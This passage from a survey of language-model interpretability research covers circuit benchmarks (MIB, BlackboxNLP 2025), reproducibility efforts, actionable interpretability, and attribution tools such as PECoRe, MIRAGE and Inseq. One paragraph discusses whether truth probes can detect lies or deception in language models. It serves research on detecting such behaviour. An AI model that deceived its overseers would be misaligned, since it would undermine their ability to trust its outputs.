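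Sutter's team showed that a powerful enough map can fit almost any algorithm to a network, so a decomposition that succeeds at changing the output is not necessarily acceptable.

Another problem is that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network and for what it stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. In Gemma's agreement circuit, for instance, the vehicle is a direction in the output of one attention head, and the content is whether the subject is singular or plural. Which contents a model represents and which vehicles carry them are separate questions. The team also cites Harding's argument that repeatedly removing the directions found by linear probes, as Elazar's group did, cannot separate the property of interest from others that vary with it.

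The third problem is detecting deception. On the standard philosophical account, lying requires a belief that the statement is false, and deceiving requires an intention to mislead, so a probe that detects false statements does not necessarily detect lies. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that early "truth" probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. In response, researchers built better datasets and added interventions. Herrmann, then at Groningen, spoke about standards for belief in language models at an InDeep meeting in September 2024.

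This exchange is good evidence that philosophers can improve experiments. The paper gives less evidence that the field needs philosophers for decomposition. Its main example there is that work on causal abstraction cites philosophers of causation.

### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested new circuit methods on their own tasks with their own measures, which made it hard to tell which method worked best. Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, MIB, to make the results comparable. Most of the team worked in the United States and Israel, but it also included Hanna in Amsterdam, Alessandro Stolfo at ETH Zurich and Shun Shao at Cambridge.

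The benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: Wang's name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The correct answers to a final test set are private, and the test sentences for the name task use names that do not appear in the public data.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The organisers build circuits of increasing size from this ranking and calculate the circuit faithfulness f of each. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

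CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full model, including its mistakes. If every circuit matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If every circuit did one and a half times as well as the model, CPR would improve to 1.5, but CMD would worsen to 0.5.

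In practice, the organisers measure f at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and estimate the areas from those measurements. Covering many sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range, although Hanna's circuits for agreement and coloured objects were well below that size. A method that failed completely below 10% could still have a CMD of about 0.1.

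The second track tests whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that holds a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The organisers replace that part with the same part from another input's hidden state and score the method by interchange intervention accuracy, the measure Sutter's team used. The track adds a fifth task, on the country, continent and language of cities.

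### The 2025 shared task

Language researchers founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. For its November 2025 meeting in Suzhou, China, the workshop turned the benchmark into an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. The organisers included Mohebbi of Tilburg, Sarti of Groningen and Martin Tutek of Zagreb.

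Three teams entered the circuit track:

- A team from LMU Munich that included Barbara Plank and Hinrich Schütze combined several methods. Its best entry averaged the scores of three versions of edge attribution patching and a slower method that learns which edges to remove.
- A team from the Technion in Israel recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges that switched between helping and hurting the task. It then chose the best set of edges with an optimisation program.
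- A team from the Politecnico di Milano scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table compares their results on the name task with those of EAP-IG, the method from Hanna's group. Higher CPR and lower CMD scores are better.

| Method | GPT-2, CPR | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen 2.5, CPR | Qwen 2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Munich, combined | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
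| Technion | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Milan | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The CPR and CMD in the same table row must come from different circuits, because circuits that average 2.43 times the model's performance cannot also be within 0.03 of it. The circuits that perform a task best are evidently not the ones that best explain how the model does it.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. Munich did best on CPR and the Technion did especially well on CMD, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama the Technion's CMD was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Many results are missing, and the organisers did not compare how much computing the methods used. Most CMD improvements on the name task were only about 0.01, so there was little room to improve on EAP-IG there.

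The benchmark also includes a small model that researchers trained to use a known circuit for the name task, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the right edges highest. EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of plain edge attribution patching, although it usually did as well or better on CMD. Hanna's own experiments also showed that a method's success at finding the expected edges can differ from its success at finding a faithful circuit.

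Only one team, also from Munich and with several of the same members, entered the variable track. It started from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden state that places a variable in a few dimensions. The team made two versions, one adding a simple non-linear function and the other a small neural network. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

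| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole hidden state | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Ordinary dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Munich, simple function | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Munich, neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – |

The sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse than the hidden state's ordinary dimensions, which fits the Oslo study, where they failed to control the output language. The Munich methods clearly beat DAS on cities but not on the carried digit.

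Arad and colleagues treated the gains with caution. They cited Sutter's theorem and compared the problem to the old worry that a probe might memorise its task. The Munich team used its neural network only during training, which may reduce the risk, but the organisers still asked for more controls. The simpler version did about as well, which is reassuring because it has less capacity to compute the variable itself.

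### Reproducibility in 2026

BlackboxNLP announced a special track on reproducing established results for its ninth workshop, held with the EMNLP conference in Budapest in October 2026. Its *Call for Papers* asks for reproductions that use random baselines, effect sizes, and new models or datasets, because popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman had shown this for probes in 2018.

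An accompanying BlackboxNLP challenge suggested four ways to test a paper: strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method one at a time, try it on other models and tasks, or change how it measures success. It welcomed negative results, which are usually hard to publish.

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Darmstadt for building experiments from separate steps. Each step has defined inputs and outputs, so researchers can combine tools from different libraries without converting the results by hand. The team used the framework to reproduce two established studies.

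### The demand for useful results

A reproducible finding may still be useless outside the field. In December 2025, InDeep held a workshop in Groningen to mark Sarti's doctorate. Titov gave a talk there called "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability", and Sarti's thesis is titled *From Insights to Impact: Actionable Interpretability for Neural Machine Translation*.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, make the argument in detail in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call a study actionable if it leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability. They rate each study on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests that action. They rate Wang's circuit for the name task low on both, but value it as groundwork.

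They blame the lack of practical impact partly on incentives, since a paper can succeed on the novelty of its method alone. They also blame artificial tasks that involve predicting a single token, and weak comparisons. In one benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's output better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

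Orgad and colleagues add that practical use is a stricter test of whether a finding is true. This holds only when the application depends on the explanation being right, as when someone repairs a model by changing the component supposedly at fault. Google's probes for harmful requests don't meet this condition, because they are useful whether or not Gemini itself uses the information they detect.

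### From translation to citations

Sarti's research on translation provides an example of an actionable method. The right translation of a sentence often depends on earlier sentences, and a translator who doubts a word in a machine translation may want to know what it was based on. With colleagues in Groningen and Tilburg, Sarti introduced PECoRe, a method for finding this out, in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023).

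As an invented example, suppose a model translates "It is in the kitchen" into French after the sentence "The lamp is new". Because "lampe" is feminine, the translation should begin with "Elle".

1. The model translates the sentence with the earlier one available and writes "Elle est dans la cuisine".
2. The model processes the same translation again without the earlier sentence. PECoRe compares its predictions at each word and marks those that change most, here "Elle".
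3. For each marked word, PECoRe records what the model would have preferred without the earlier sentence, here "Il".
4. An attribution method scores how much each earlier word favoured "Elle" over "Il". The highest scores should go to "lamp".

Because of the second step, nobody has to decide beforehand which words to explain. The last step explains why a model chose one word over another, as ALTI-Logit does for "has" and "have".

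Sarti and his co-authors compared the method's choices with human annotations of several kinds of context dependence. They then applied it to ordinary, unannotated translations, where it found both sensible and questionable uses of context. Agreement with annotators measures what the Copenhagen group calls plausibility. The evidence that a marked word depends on the context is stronger, because it comes from removing the context. The link to a particular earlier word relies on the attribution method and shares its weaknesses.

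Jirui Qi, Sarti, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza extended the method to question answering in *MIRAGE* (2024), where the context is a set of retrieved documents instead of earlier sentences. The method finds the words in an answer that depend on these documents and cites the documents that contributed most to those words. The usual alternative is to ask the model to write its own citations, but it may cite documents that do not exist or that it did not use.

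The citations agreed well with human judgements on questions in several languages, and on open-ended questions they were about as good as those the model wrote itself. The method's main advantage is therefore that it bases citations on the model's computation. This also limits it to models whose internal states are accessible, a restriction that Orgad and colleagues see as a general barrier to practical use.

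### Inseq and circuit-tracer

Two open-source libraries let other researchers use these methods without programming them. *Inseq* (2023), which Sarti developed with colleagues in Berlin, Amsterdam and elsewhere, applies many attribution methods to models that generate text and can run PECoRe. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer with researchers at Anthropic. It uses transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features, to draw a graph of the features that led to a prediction. Researchers can then change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

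Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested whether people outside the field can understand the results of such analyses. Their web application, from Berlin, uses Inseq for attribution and its own transcoder for circuits in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A second model describes the resulting charts in words.

Eighteen computer science students used the application and answered three questions about each type of analysis. Novices got 95% right and experienced users 100%. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the descriptions narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the high scores may mean that the questions were too easy to reveal one. The students rated the attribution page, with its heatmap of influential words, significantly lower than the page on circuits.
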